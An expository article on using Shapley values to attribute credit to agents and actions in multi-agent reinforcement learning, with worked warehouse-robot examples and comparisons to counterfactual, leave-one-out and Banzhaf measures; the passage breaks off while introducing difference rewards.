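# Shapley values as explanations of single episodes and actions in multi-agent systems

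## What is a Shapley value, and what can one ask about an episode?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among its participants. Each participant gets the average of what it adds to every group it could have joined. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 within cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might split the gains. Machine-learning researchers later used it to explain the outputs of trained models, treating the model's inputs as the participants, and then to measure how much each artificial agent in a team contributes to the team's result. They disagree about whether such an average can also explain a single run of the team or a single decision within a run.

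### Agents, policies and episodes

As an example, three warehouse robots have to move a parcel through a door. A can open the door, and B and C can each carry the parcel through it. The team earns a reward of 10 if the parcel reaches the other side and nothing if it doesn't.

The usual model of such a team is a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (door shut, parcel on the floor), every agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the actions. An agent's policy is the rule, often random, by which it picks an action in each state. In the notation of *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), agents 1 to n with policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ take the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$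 in state $s$ with probability $\pi_1(a_1|s)\cdots\pi_n(a_n|s)$. The probability that state $s'$ follows is $T(s'|s,a)$.

An episode (also called a trajectory or run) is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually shrunk by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The robots collect at most one reward, so we can ignore discounting here, and the return is either 10 or 0.

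Both the policies and the environment involve chance, so the same three robots with the same policies can deliver the parcel on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Most of the difficulty in explaining an episode comes from the difference between what a team does on average and what it did in that episode.

### The formula

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$, a subset of players treated as present. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) takes $v(S)$ to be what the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever everybody else does. For learning agents, $v(S)$ has to be interpreted differently, because a simulator usually needs some action from every robot, including those treated as absent. The baseline is whatever replaces an absent player. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet,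 Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) treats the agents as players and $v(S)$ as the coalition's expected total payoff. In the delivery robot example, if an absent robot stays parked, then $v(S) = 10$ when $S$ contains A and at least one of B and C, and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise.

The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted sum of these changes over all coalitions that lack $i$:

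$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The weights look arbitrary until one pictures the players entering a room one at a time. There are $n!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of them the players already inside when $i$ arrives are exactly the members of $S$. So the same number is also a plain average over orders,

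$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \bigl[v(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(O))\bigr]$$

where $O$ runs over all the orders and $P_i(O)$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in order $O$. With three robots there are only six orders, and one can write them all down.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
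| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

A adds nothing when it comes first, because an open door without a carrier delivers no parcel, and it adds the full 10 in the other four orders: 40/6 = 6.67. B adds something only when it arrives directly after A with C still outside, which happens once in six: 10/6 = 1.67. The weighted sum agrees. For B the only coalition with a nonzero marginal contribution is {A}, its weight is 1!·1!/3! = 1/6, and 10/6 is again 1.67. (Removing B from the full team and leaving the others in place, the leave-one-out effect, would cost nothing at all, since C can carry the parcel.)

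The delivery example is a scaled-up version of a game familiar to economists. Shapley analysed a market in which a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar and single gloves are worthless. When one trader holds a glove of one kind and two traders each hold one of the other kind, the lone trader's Shapley value is 0.667 and the other two get 0.167 each, which are the values in the delivery example divided by ten. The lone trader gets more, but the other two still get something, whereas they would get nothing under a competitive price.

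A player's Shapley value can also be out of proportion to its size. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a parliament of 100 in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3.

### Why this average and not another

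Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division ought to meet. Current papers usually list four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole result, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. For the robots, 6.67 + 1.67 + 1.67 = 10, up to rounding.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. B and C are interchangeable, so they get the same.
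- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. A fourth robot that never leaves its charger would get nothing.
- Linearity: $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha\phi_i(u) + \beta\phi_i(v)$. If a day's result is the sum of two deliveries, a robot's share for the day is the sum of its shares in each.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions. If a team earns 1 when it includes every member of a group $T$ and 0 otherwise, the first three conditions require that players outside $T$ get nothing and those inside split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares too. The delivery game is 10 times the game for {A, B}, plus 10 times the game for {A, C}, minus 10 times the game for {A, B, C} (the subtraction stops the full team from earning 20). A's share is then 5 + 5 − 3.33 = 6.67, and B's is 5 − 3.33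 = 1.67.

Shapley needed only three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states in symbols. His efficiency axiom applies to any group that contains all the players who matter, so null players must get zero. Beechey and colleagues state efficiency for the full team only, but write that the null-player condition still follows from the other three. This seems to be a mistake, because giving every player $v(N)/n$ satisfies the other three conditions as they word them, yet gives the parked robot 2.5 instead of zero.

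The axioms constrain how one divides the result of a given game, but not whether that game was the right one to choose. *A value for n-person games* (2009), a reprint of Shapley's 1953 paper, lists among its inherited assumptions that characteristic functions (Shapley's name for $v$) represent games adequately. This assumption may be harmless for an economist dividing a crop, but it is the one to examine when explaining what went wrong in a particular episode.

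### Four questions

Suppose that one morning A opened the door, B carried the parcel through, and C waited. The warehouse manager might want to know any of the following.

1. How much does C contribute on average?
2. What would happen to the average return if an engineer changed C's policy, say so that it never waits?
3. Would the parcel have arrived this morning if B had waited too?
4. Why did B choose to lift the parcel?

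The first three roughly match the computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification of causal questions. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the classification, calls its levels association, intervention and counterfactuals, and matches them with seeing, doing and imagining. How likely a disease is, given a symptom, is a question of association. Whether an aspirin will cure a headache is a question of intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a counterfactual question, because it concerns what would have happened without the aspirin when we already know what did happen. Information from a higher level can answer questions at lower levels, but generally not the reverse.

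The first question can belong to either of two levels, because "contributes" can refer to an association or to the effect of an intervention. If the manager compares old logs of runs with and without C, she finds an association, which may mislead her (perhaps the dispatcher sends C only on difficult days). If she runs the team with C switched off, she intervenes, and the resulting average belongs on the second level.

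*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses a drug example to show how far apart the levels can be. In its imaginary population, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to patients with a natural resistance, the ones it helps. Among the patients who didn't take it and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. These figures all describe the same population, but they measure different quantities, so none is a better estimate of another.

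Unlike the others, the fourth question is about the action itself rather than the return, so the answer has to come from B's policy and what B observed. A robot may lift a parcel for a reason unrelated to whether lifting it helped.

### Structural causal models

Researchers give the third question a definite meaning by writing the system as a structural causal model. The model has background variables $U$ (the noise), modelled variables $V$, an equation that computes each modelled variable from other variables and noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Once the noise is fixed, the equations determine every modelled variable. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant.

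A bet on a coin is enough to show the point. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, imagine an offer of 10,000 dollars for predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Let $X$ be the guess (1 for heads), $U$ the coin, and $Y$ the win:

$$Y = 1 \text{ if } X = U, \text{ and } Y = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

On average, guessing heads is no better or worse than guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But you guessed heads and lost, so the coin showed tails, and guessing tails would have won. The counterfactual effect in this round is therefore the full 10,000 dollars.

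In a rigged version of the bet, the guess doesn't matter and you win whenever the coin shows heads: $Y = U$. Someone who sees only guesses and wins can't tell the two bets apart, even if they choose the guesses, because half the rounds win either way. But a player who guessed heads and lost would have won the first bet by guessing tails, and would still have lost the second. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same two equations, with a treatment for the guess and recovery for the win, to show that even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual completely undetermined. They also prove that a model drawn at random will almost never be one in which experiments settle every counterfactual, though such models exist, including some fully deterministic ones.

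A Markov decision process has the same gap. It supplies the probability of each next state, and Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this does not tell anyone which next state would have followed in a given run had an agent acted differently. Their remedy is to rewrite the transitions and the policies as equations with noise terms. In the simplest version, where every agent sees the whole state,

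$$S_t = f(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = g_i(S_t, U_{A_{i,t}})$$

Nobody observes the noise directly, so one first infers from the observed run which noise values could have produced it. One then changes the action in question and solves the equations again using only those values (*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, 2024).

Suppose that on the morning when B carried the parcel and C waited, C moved after B and had one chance to act, and that its policy was to step forward half the time, whether or not the parcel was still on the floor. What C would have done if B had waited depends on how C's policy uses chance. If one hidden coin decides C's move in the same way in both situations, C would have waited again and the return would have been 0. If the coin works in opposite ways in the two situations, C would have carried the parcel and the return would have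 been 10. If each situation has its own coin, the best estimate of the return is 5. All three sets of equations describe the same policy, and no number of further runs would show which is right. Wang and colleagues say that counterfactuals in general rest on stronger and often untestable assumptions, and here the assumption is about how a robot uses its random numbers. The problem is much smaller if the robots are deterministic or if an engineer can replay the program with its stored random seed.

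### What the formula leaves open

Shapley's formula does not refer to any of these levels. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) distinguishes observational, interventional and counterfactual Shapley values. Counterfactual Shapley values compare one observed event with what would have happened otherwise. All three kinds average over joining orders in the same way, but they average different quantities.

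The Shapley formula fixes only the averaging, so the choice of $v(S)$ determines which question the result answers. In the robot example, suppose the players are the three actions from that morning, "wait" replaces any action left out of $S$, and $v(S)$ is the return the run would then have had. C waited anyway, so $v(S) = 10$ exactly when $S$ contains the actions of both A and B, and the Shapley values for A, B and C are 5, 5 and 0. With whole robots as players, they were 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67. Both calculations are correct, but the values for whole robots describe what the robots can do for a team, while the values for actions describe what they did that morning.

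## Why are Shapley values said not to explain a single episode?

Heuillet and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each trained agent contributes to its team. They judged that the values did this well, but warned in the same paper that they can explain neither a single episode nor a single action. The warning is correct for the values they computed, but whether it holds for Shapley values in general depends on which features of their method come from the formula and which come from the game they applied it to.

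### Estimating the values by running the team

Using the formula directly requires $v(S)$ for every coalition, and $n$ agents form $2^n$ coalitions, which is 8 for three agents and more than a million for twenty. If the agents or the environment behave randomly, each coalition also needs more than one episode, because $v(S)$ is an expected payoff and the payoff from a single run may differ from it. Heuillet and colleagues therefore estimate the Shapley values by random sampling (the Monte Carlo method). For agent $i$, they do this as follows.

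1. Draw a random coalition that includes $i$.
2. Run one episode with that coalition and record the team's total reward, $r_{+i}$.
3. Run another episode with the same coalition minus $i$ and record the total reward, $r_{-i}$.
4. Do this $M$ times and average the differences.

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r^m_{+i} - r^m_{-i}\bigr)$$

Researchers call such a simulated episode a rollout. The method needs $2M$ rollouts per agent, or $2Mn$ for a team of $n$ agents. With $M = 1{,}000$ and twenty agents, that makes 40,000 rollouts, far fewer than it would take to run all of the roughly one million coalitions. With three agents the saving is small, since the method needs 6,000 rollouts and running each of the eight coalitions a thousand times needs 8,000. In one of the environments tested, $M = 1{,}000$ took about ten hours for five agents on a six-core processor.

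The first step needs some care, because "a random coalition" can mean several things. If all coalitions are equally likely, the average difference is a different quantity, the Banzhaf value, as *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) explains. For the three delivery robots of the original example the Banzhaf values are 7.5 for A and 2.5 each for B and C, which add up to 12.5 although the team only ever earns 10. To get Shapley values, one can shuffle all the players and take those who come before $i$. Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024), in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of drawing a coalition $C$ that lacks $i$:

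$$p_i(C) = \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}$$

This is the weight from Shapley's formula in another notation. It is equivalent to picking the coalition's size first, with every size from 0 to $n-1$ equally likely, and then picking its members at random. For B, the coalition {A} comes up one time in six and gives a difference of 10, while all the others give 0. After 1,000 draws, the average difference would typically be off from the true value of 1.67 by about 0.1.

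For the third step, Heuillet and colleagues try three baselines. The absent agent copies the actions of a randomly chosen trained agent in the coalition, acts at random, or does nothing.

### Predator-Prey and Harvest

Their first environment was Predator-Prey, a simulated chase in which three predators try to catch a faster prey. They trained five separate models with the same settings because training is random and its results vary. The predators were equally fast, but some caught the prey more often than others over 10,000 episodes. The estimated Shapley values, with $M = 1{,}000$ and random actions as the baseline, ranked the predators in the same order as their number of catches.

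To check the sampling, Heuillet and colleagues also ran every coalition for 1,000 episodes and applied the full Shapley formula. They call the results exact because no coalition is missing, although each coalition's payoff is still an average over a sample of episodes. The sampled estimates differed from these values by 5% on average.

They then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and the prey a speed of 1.3. The fastest predator caught the prey most often and had the highest Shapley value, and the slowest caught it least often and had the lowest value. The estimates were within about 8% of the exact values for the two faster predators but 53% off for the slowest. The slowest predator's value was close to zero, so a small error was a large percentage of it.

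The 5% and 8% show that sampling coalitions is a workable substitute for going through all of them, but not that a Shapley value is the right measure of contribution. The evidence for that is the match between Shapley values and catches. Catches are a rough measure, since a predator that blocks the prey's escape may matter a great deal without ever catching anything. Heuillet and colleagues make a similar point when they note that rewarding only the catcher would overlook team strategies.

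Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the test with the same three speeds, but with predators they had trained using another algorithm. The predators' shares of the catches didn't follow their speeds, but the Shapley values, averaged over many situations, still followed the catches. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that the values reflect what the trained predators do and not just how fast they can move, though this test also judges the values by comparing them with catches.

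The second environment, Harvest, gives a more useful result. Six agents pick apples on a small map, and a tree that loses all its apples stops producing, so the agents do badly if they are greedy. With "do nothing" as the baseline, five agents had roughly equal Shapley values and the sixth had a value near zero. When Heuillet and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw the sixth one wander about without picking apples, and sometimes bump into the edge of the map, which costs reward. They took it out and ran the other five again. The team's reward stayed at around 450, and the values of the remaining agents hardly changed. (They also recomputed the values at intervals during training.)

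Here the Shapley value led to a testable prediction, which turned out to be correct. The test was necessary because an average near zero can also come from an agent that helps some coalitions and harms others. Heuillet and colleagues go further and suggest that training five agents from the start might be enough. The test doesn't settle that, because it removed an agent from a team that had already learned to work around it, and five agents trained without a sixth might learn to behave quite differently.

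### What replaces an absent agent

In Harvest, the choice of baseline made a large difference to the Shapley values. The values under "do nothing" differed from those under "copy another agent" by 73.1 reward units on average, nearly the 75 each agent would get if the team's 450 were split equally among the six. The values under "copy another agent" and "act at random" differed by only 20.5.

Heuillet and colleagues found lower values with the two moving baselines and attributed this to interference. In their account, an agent moving without purpose strips trees and hits the edges of the map, and the penalties lower the reward of most coalitions. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation because, by the efficiency condition, Shapley values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The full team has no absent members, so $v(N)$ is the same under every baseline. If the values are lower overall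 when absent agents act at random, then $v(\emptyset)$ must be higher, so a team made up entirely of random movers earns more than a team that stands still. Random movers probably pick some apples by accident, and the real agents then get credit only for what they add to that.

In the original delivery example, an absent robot stays parked, and A, B and C get Shapley values of 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67. If an absent A instead moves at random and opens the door half the time, while absent carriers still deliver nothing, B and C earn 5 on average without A. Every robot's Shapley value is then 3.33, so A's value halves even though A's own behaviour has not changed.

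Heuillet and colleagues recommend "do nothing" as the most neutral baseline where the environment allows it. It is probably the best of the three if the manager wants to know what a robot adds compared with having it switched off. But "do nothing" can be ambiguous. Ruggeri and colleagues also apply their method to mobile-phone antennas that adjust their tilt. They represent an absent antenna by cutting its transmission power to zero, but doing nothing could also mean keeping its tilt unchanged. The two choices would lead to different values, because an antenna still serves its users when its tilt is fixed but not when its power is cut.

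The same problem arises in teams of language-model agents. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare several baselines for such teams. One removes an agent, and another keeps the agent's role but runs it on a different model. They measured how evenly the Shapley values were spread using a normalised entropy, which is 1 when all agents have values of equal size and 0 when one agent has all the credit. In teams with a central coordinator, working on planning tasks in a Minecraft-like world, the entropy was 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when their models were changed. Removing the coordinator breaks the team, so it gets much of the credit. If it runs on a different model instead, the team still has a coordinator, and the credit is spread more evenly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the baselines define different games with different Shapley values, and that an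 agent has no single importance that a better method could find.

### The reasons behind the objection

Heuillet and colleagues describe a Shapley value as "an average metric of each player's contribution" and say that one has to compare several games to obtain it. They add that particular episodes and actions cannot be compared because of chance in the environment and in the agents' own behaviour. A separate obstacle is that the players in their set-up are agents, so an individual action receives no Shapley value.

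(They also say that the values can't give the contribution of one episode to learning. That is a question about training, and the natural players for it would be the training episodes themselves.)

The choice of players is the easiest of these obstacles to remove. The players can be actions, as they were for the morning when C waited. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) take a recorded run of a simulated economy, market or social network that ended in an extreme event such as a crash, and make every action in the run a player. For a coalition $S$, they run the simulation again, keeping the actions in $S$ as recorded and replacing the rest with actions that experts have marked as safe. The risk at the end of the new run is $v(S)$. Four agents acting over five time steps make 20 players, which have over a million coalitions. This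 requires more computation, but the formula stays the same.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the objection to all methods that use Shapley values to explain decisions in reinforcement learning, because they struggle to explain specific choices of action. This partly concerns the manager's fourth question, why B chose to lift the parcel. No division of the return among agents or actions will answer that question.

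### Two averages

Heuillet and colleagues correctly call the Shapley value an average, and their estimate contains two averages. The first is over the coalitions that an agent could join, and it cannot be dropped because it is part of Shapley's formula. The second is over episodes, and it is there because they defined $v(S)$ as an expected payoff.

The second average is optional, but often sensible. Lu and colleagues also use it, defining $v(S)$ as the expected score over a range of tasks and over the system's randomness, because they want to know which agent to change in general and treat repairing individual runs as a separate job. But one can also hold the randomness fixed and ask what each coalition would have earned under it.

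*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), a paper about estimating Shapley values efficiently, has a convenient notation for this. Write the payoff as $V(S, U)$, where $U$ stands for everything that chance decides. Once $U$ has a definite value $u$, the payoff $v_u(S) = V(S, u)$ is an ordinary game with ordinary Shapley values. Averaging over $U$ gives another ordinary game, $\bar v(S) = \mathbb{E}_U[V(S,U)]$. The linearity condition connects the two:

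$$\phi_i(\bar v) = \mathbb{E}_U\bigl[\phi_i(v_U)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value of the average game is the average of the Shapley values under each possible state of luck.

In the delivery example, suppose A always opens the door, but B's and C's grips each hold only half the time, independently of each other. Absent robots are parked again. A with one carrier now delivers half the time, so $\bar v$ is 5 for {A, B} and for {A, C}. The full team fails only when both grips fail, so $\bar v$ is 7.5 for {A, B, C}. Every other coalition earns nothing.

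Across the six joining orders, A adds 0 twice (when it joins first), 5 twice (when it joins second) and 7.5 twice (when it joins last), so its Shapley value is 25/6 = 4.17. B adds 5 in the one order where it joins after A and before C, 2.5 in the two orders where it joins last, and 0 in the other three, so its value is 10/6 = 1.67. C's value is the same. The weak grips lower A's value from 6.67 to 4.17 but leave the carriers' values unchanged, because B and C succeed less often but each now adds value as a backup for the other.

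There are only four possible states of luck, all equally likely, and each has its own game.

| Which grips hold | Return of the full team | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Only B's | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only C's | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.17 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If both grips hold, the game is the same as in the original example. If only B's holds, A and B can deliver only together and C can't help anyone, so A and B split the 10. The bottom row is the average of the four rows above it, and it matches what we got from the average game, as linearity requires.

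Suppose that one morning only B's grip held. In the average game, B and C each have a value of 1.67, but for that morning B's value is 5 and C's is 0. A manager who read 1.67 as B's share of that delivery would understate it by a factor of three and give C credit for a parcel it dropped. So Heuillet and colleagues are right that their values don't describe the episode. But the same formula also gives Shapley values for the episode itself, even with whole robots as the players.

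The same distinction arises outside robotics. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) considers players whose data are random and defines a separate Shapley value for each realisation of the data. In its simplest example, every player independently adds a random amount to the total. A player's Shapley value in one realisation is the amount it added, and its expected Shapley value is the mean of that amount, which can differ from what the player added in any single realisation.

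### Why the average can't be turned back into an episode

Even with plenty of data about every coalition, we can't work backwards from the average to a single episode, as a second warehouse shows. Its robots never lose their grip, but its parcels differ in weight. Half are light enough for B or C to carry alone, a quarter need both robots, and a quarter are too heavy even for both.

In the second warehouse, as in the first, A with one carrier delivers half the time and the full team delivers three quarters of the time. Every coalition has the same success rate in both places, so the average games are identical and have the same Shapley values of 4.17, 1.67 and 1.67. But the individual episodes differ. When a parcel needs both carriers, all three robots are needed and get 3.33 each. That split never occurs in the first warehouse, and the first warehouse's split of 5, 5 and 0 never occurs in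 the second. So someone who knew each coalition's exact success rate, and knew that the full team had delivered this morning, still couldn't say what B's share of the delivery was.

Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, prove general results that apply here. They study games with random payoffs to explain Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that include a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. The Shapley value of such a game is itself random. It satisfies Shapley's axioms in every realisation, and its mean is the Shapley value of the average game. Its variance, however, depends on the covariances between the payoffs of different coalitions, that is, on whether the coalitions tend to succeed and fail together. In the first warehouse {A, B} and {A, C} succeed independently, and in the second they always succeed or fail together. B's value has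 the same mean in both, but its variance is three times as large in the first (4.17 against 1.39).

Ordinary test runs don't reveal these covariances, because each run involves only one coalition and the luck changes from run to run. To learn how {A, B} and {A, C} would have done on the same morning, one has to run both under the same conditions or know enough about the grips and parcels to work it out.

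### When are two episodes comparable?

The claim that chance makes episodes incomparable is true of the episodes that Heuillet and colleagues compare. Suppose that, in the first warehouse, we want B's marginal contribution to the coalition of A and C. We run the full team once, and then A and C once. The full team succeeds with probability 3/4 and the pair with probability 1/2, and the two runs are independent. The difference is therefore +10 with probability 3/8, 0 with probability 1/2, and −10 with probability 1/8.

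The average of these is 2.5, as it should be, but a single pair can be misleading. A difference of −10 looks as if B made the team lose a parcel, which B can't do in this game. It only means that C's grip held in the second run and both grips failed in the first. With $M = 1{,}000$, such accidents mostly cancel out in the estimate, but they make a single pair useless as an explanation of one episode.

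If both runs in a pair have the same luck, the difference is +10 in the quarter of pairs where B's grip holds and C's doesn't, and 0 in the rest. The average is still 2.5, but each difference is now B's actual marginal contribution to that coalition under that luck, and it is never negative. The differences also vary less, so fewer than half as many pairs are needed for the same precision.

The two episodes are not comparable because their random events are drawn separately. Ruggeri and colleagues wrote their paper to address this limitation. They control the simulator, so they can start both runs from the same state with the same random seed. They then average over many seeds, so in a random environment their values describe a situation and not one episode. Where nobody can reproduce the random events, the objection still largely holds. An episode's Shapley values then depend on what one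 assumes about the noise, as does the answer to what C would have done if B had waited.

Whichever game is chosen, the Shapley value still averages over coalitions. On the morning when only B's grip held, B's value of 5 is the average of a contribution of 10, in the orders where A joins before B, and a contribution of 0, in the orders where A joins later. Half the weight in that average goes to how B would have done in teams without A, although A was there all morning. Someone who thinks an explanation of one delivery should refer only to the team that made it is objecting to Shapley's formula itself, and choosing a different game won't resolve that objection.

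## How does a Shapley value differ from removing one agent?

One way to stay close to the team that made the delivery is to take out a single agent, leave the others in place, and see how much the result changes. This is the agent's leave-one-out effect:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i(v) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

In the original delivery example, the team loses 10 if A is parked and nothing if B or C alone is parked. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 10, 0 and 0, while the Shapley values are 6.67, 1.67 and 1.67.

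### The player who joins last

The leave-one-out effect is one of the terms in Shapley's average. When $i$ is the last to join, it adds exactly $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. This happens in one order out of $n$. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, separate that term from the rest of the formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{LOO}_i(v) + \sum_{S \subsetneq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

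Of A's Shapley value of 6.67, 10/3 = 3.33 comes from the orders in which A joins last, and the other 3.33 comes from the orders in which A joins second. B adds nothing when it joins last, so its value is positive only because it would matter in a team without C. For a manager who wants to know what happens if she sells B and keeps C, the relevant number is the 0 that B adds when it joins last.

Leave-one-out effects don't have to add up to the team's result. Two small games show this. In one, two robots have to lift a heavy crate together. In the other, either robot can carry a light box alone. Each delivery earns 10.

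| Game | Player | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery example | A | 10 | 6.67 | 7.5 |
| Delivery example | B or C | 0 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Heavy crate, both needed | Either robot | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Light box, one is enough | Either robot | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The leave-one-out effects add up to 20 for the crate and 0 for the box. The Shapley values add up to 10 in both games, as efficiency requires, but each robot also gets 5 in both. With two players, a Shapley value is the average of what a robot adds alone and what it adds when it joins last. These amounts are 0 and 10 for the crate, and 10 and 0 for the box. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether losing one robot would stop the delivery or make no difference.

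Leave-one-out effects distinguish the two games, but a zero is easy to overinterpret. Each robot's zero for the box is measured with the other robot still there, and removing both lowers the team's result by 10. Interacting steps in a failed run cause a similar problem. Comparing the sum of the effects with the team's result doesn't reliably reveal such duplication. In the delivery example, the effects add up to exactly 10 even though B and C duplicate each other. It is safer to remove agents in pairs as well. Parking B and C together lowers the result by 10, while parking either one alone changes nothing. A team of six has only fifteen pairs to try.

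### A positive Shapley value does not show that the team needs the agent

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (Lei You, 2026) shows formally that a fully redundant AI model can still have a positive Shapley value. In its version of the light-box game, two models give identical outputs, and a system scores 1 whether it contains one of them or both. Each model has a Shapley value of 1/2. The paper measures redundancy separately, using the peer-inexpressible residual, which is the part of a model's behaviour that the closest fixed mixture of the other models fails to reproduce. Both models have a residual of zero because each reproduces the other perfectly.

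A simulation with a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist gave a similar result. The clone had a high Shapley value and almost no residual, while the specialist had a low Shapley value and the largest residual. In You's view, the specialist's low value is a second failure of the Shapley value, but this is less convincing. The specialist added little to the score, and someone who cares about the score has no reason to give it much credit just because it behaves differently from its peers.

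The residual shares a weakness with leave-one-out effects. Both twins have a residual of zero, but removing both would leave nothing. Anyone who uses either measure to prune a team has to remove one member at a time and remeasure each time.

The Shapley value can also understate the harm of removing an agent. Suppose a forklift breaks goods worth 10 when it drives alone, but delivers goods worth 10 when a spotter guides it. The spotter alone achieves nothing. The forklift adds −10 if it joins first and +10 if it joins last, so its Shapley value is the average, 0, even though the team would deliver nothing without it. An agent's Shapley value can therefore be higher or lower than the loss from removing it.

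### How likely are the others to be there?

The three measures in the table correspond to different assumptions about which other robots are present. Suppose each of the other robots is present with probability $p$, independently. A adds 10 if at least one carrier is present, so it adds $10\,(1-(1-p)^2)$ on average. B adds 10 if A is present and C isn't, so it adds $10\,p(1-p)$ on average.

If $p = 1$, everyone else is always there and these formulas give the leave-one-out effects, 10 and 0. If $p = 1/2$, all coalitions of the others are equally likely, and the formulas give the Banzhaf values of 7.5 and 2.5. In general, the Banzhaf value is

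$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value is what we get by averaging over every $p$ from 0 to 1, with all of them weighted equally. For B this is $\int_0^1 10\,p(1-p)\,dp = 10/6 = 1.67$. It works for any game because

$$\int_0^1 p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|-1}\,dp = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

which is the weight in Shapley's formula.

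The leave-one-out effect measures what we lose if one robot breaks down and the rest keep working. The Banzhaf value measures what a robot adds on average if each of the others is as likely to be present as absent, which might suit an experiment that switches components on and off at random. The Shapley value suits someone who has to divide a fixed sum among the robots, or who has no idea how complete the team will be. If the manager knows that each robot is out of service one day in ten, she can use $p = 0.9$ instead of any of these three measures, and then A adds 9.9 and B adds 0.9.

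### Difference rewards

Researchers in multi-agent learning have long used such comparisons to train agents. If B receives the team's whole reward, B has trouble learning from it because the reward also changes for reasons unrelated to B. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent with the difference between the actual result and the result with that agent's part blanked out. They called this the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* likens one version of it to the change in the result if the agent had "never existed".

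Later work usually calls it a difference reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, define it for a single step. If $r(s,a)$ is the team's reward for joint action $a$ in state $s$, $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, then

$$D_i = r(s, a) - r(s, (a_{-i}, c_i))$$

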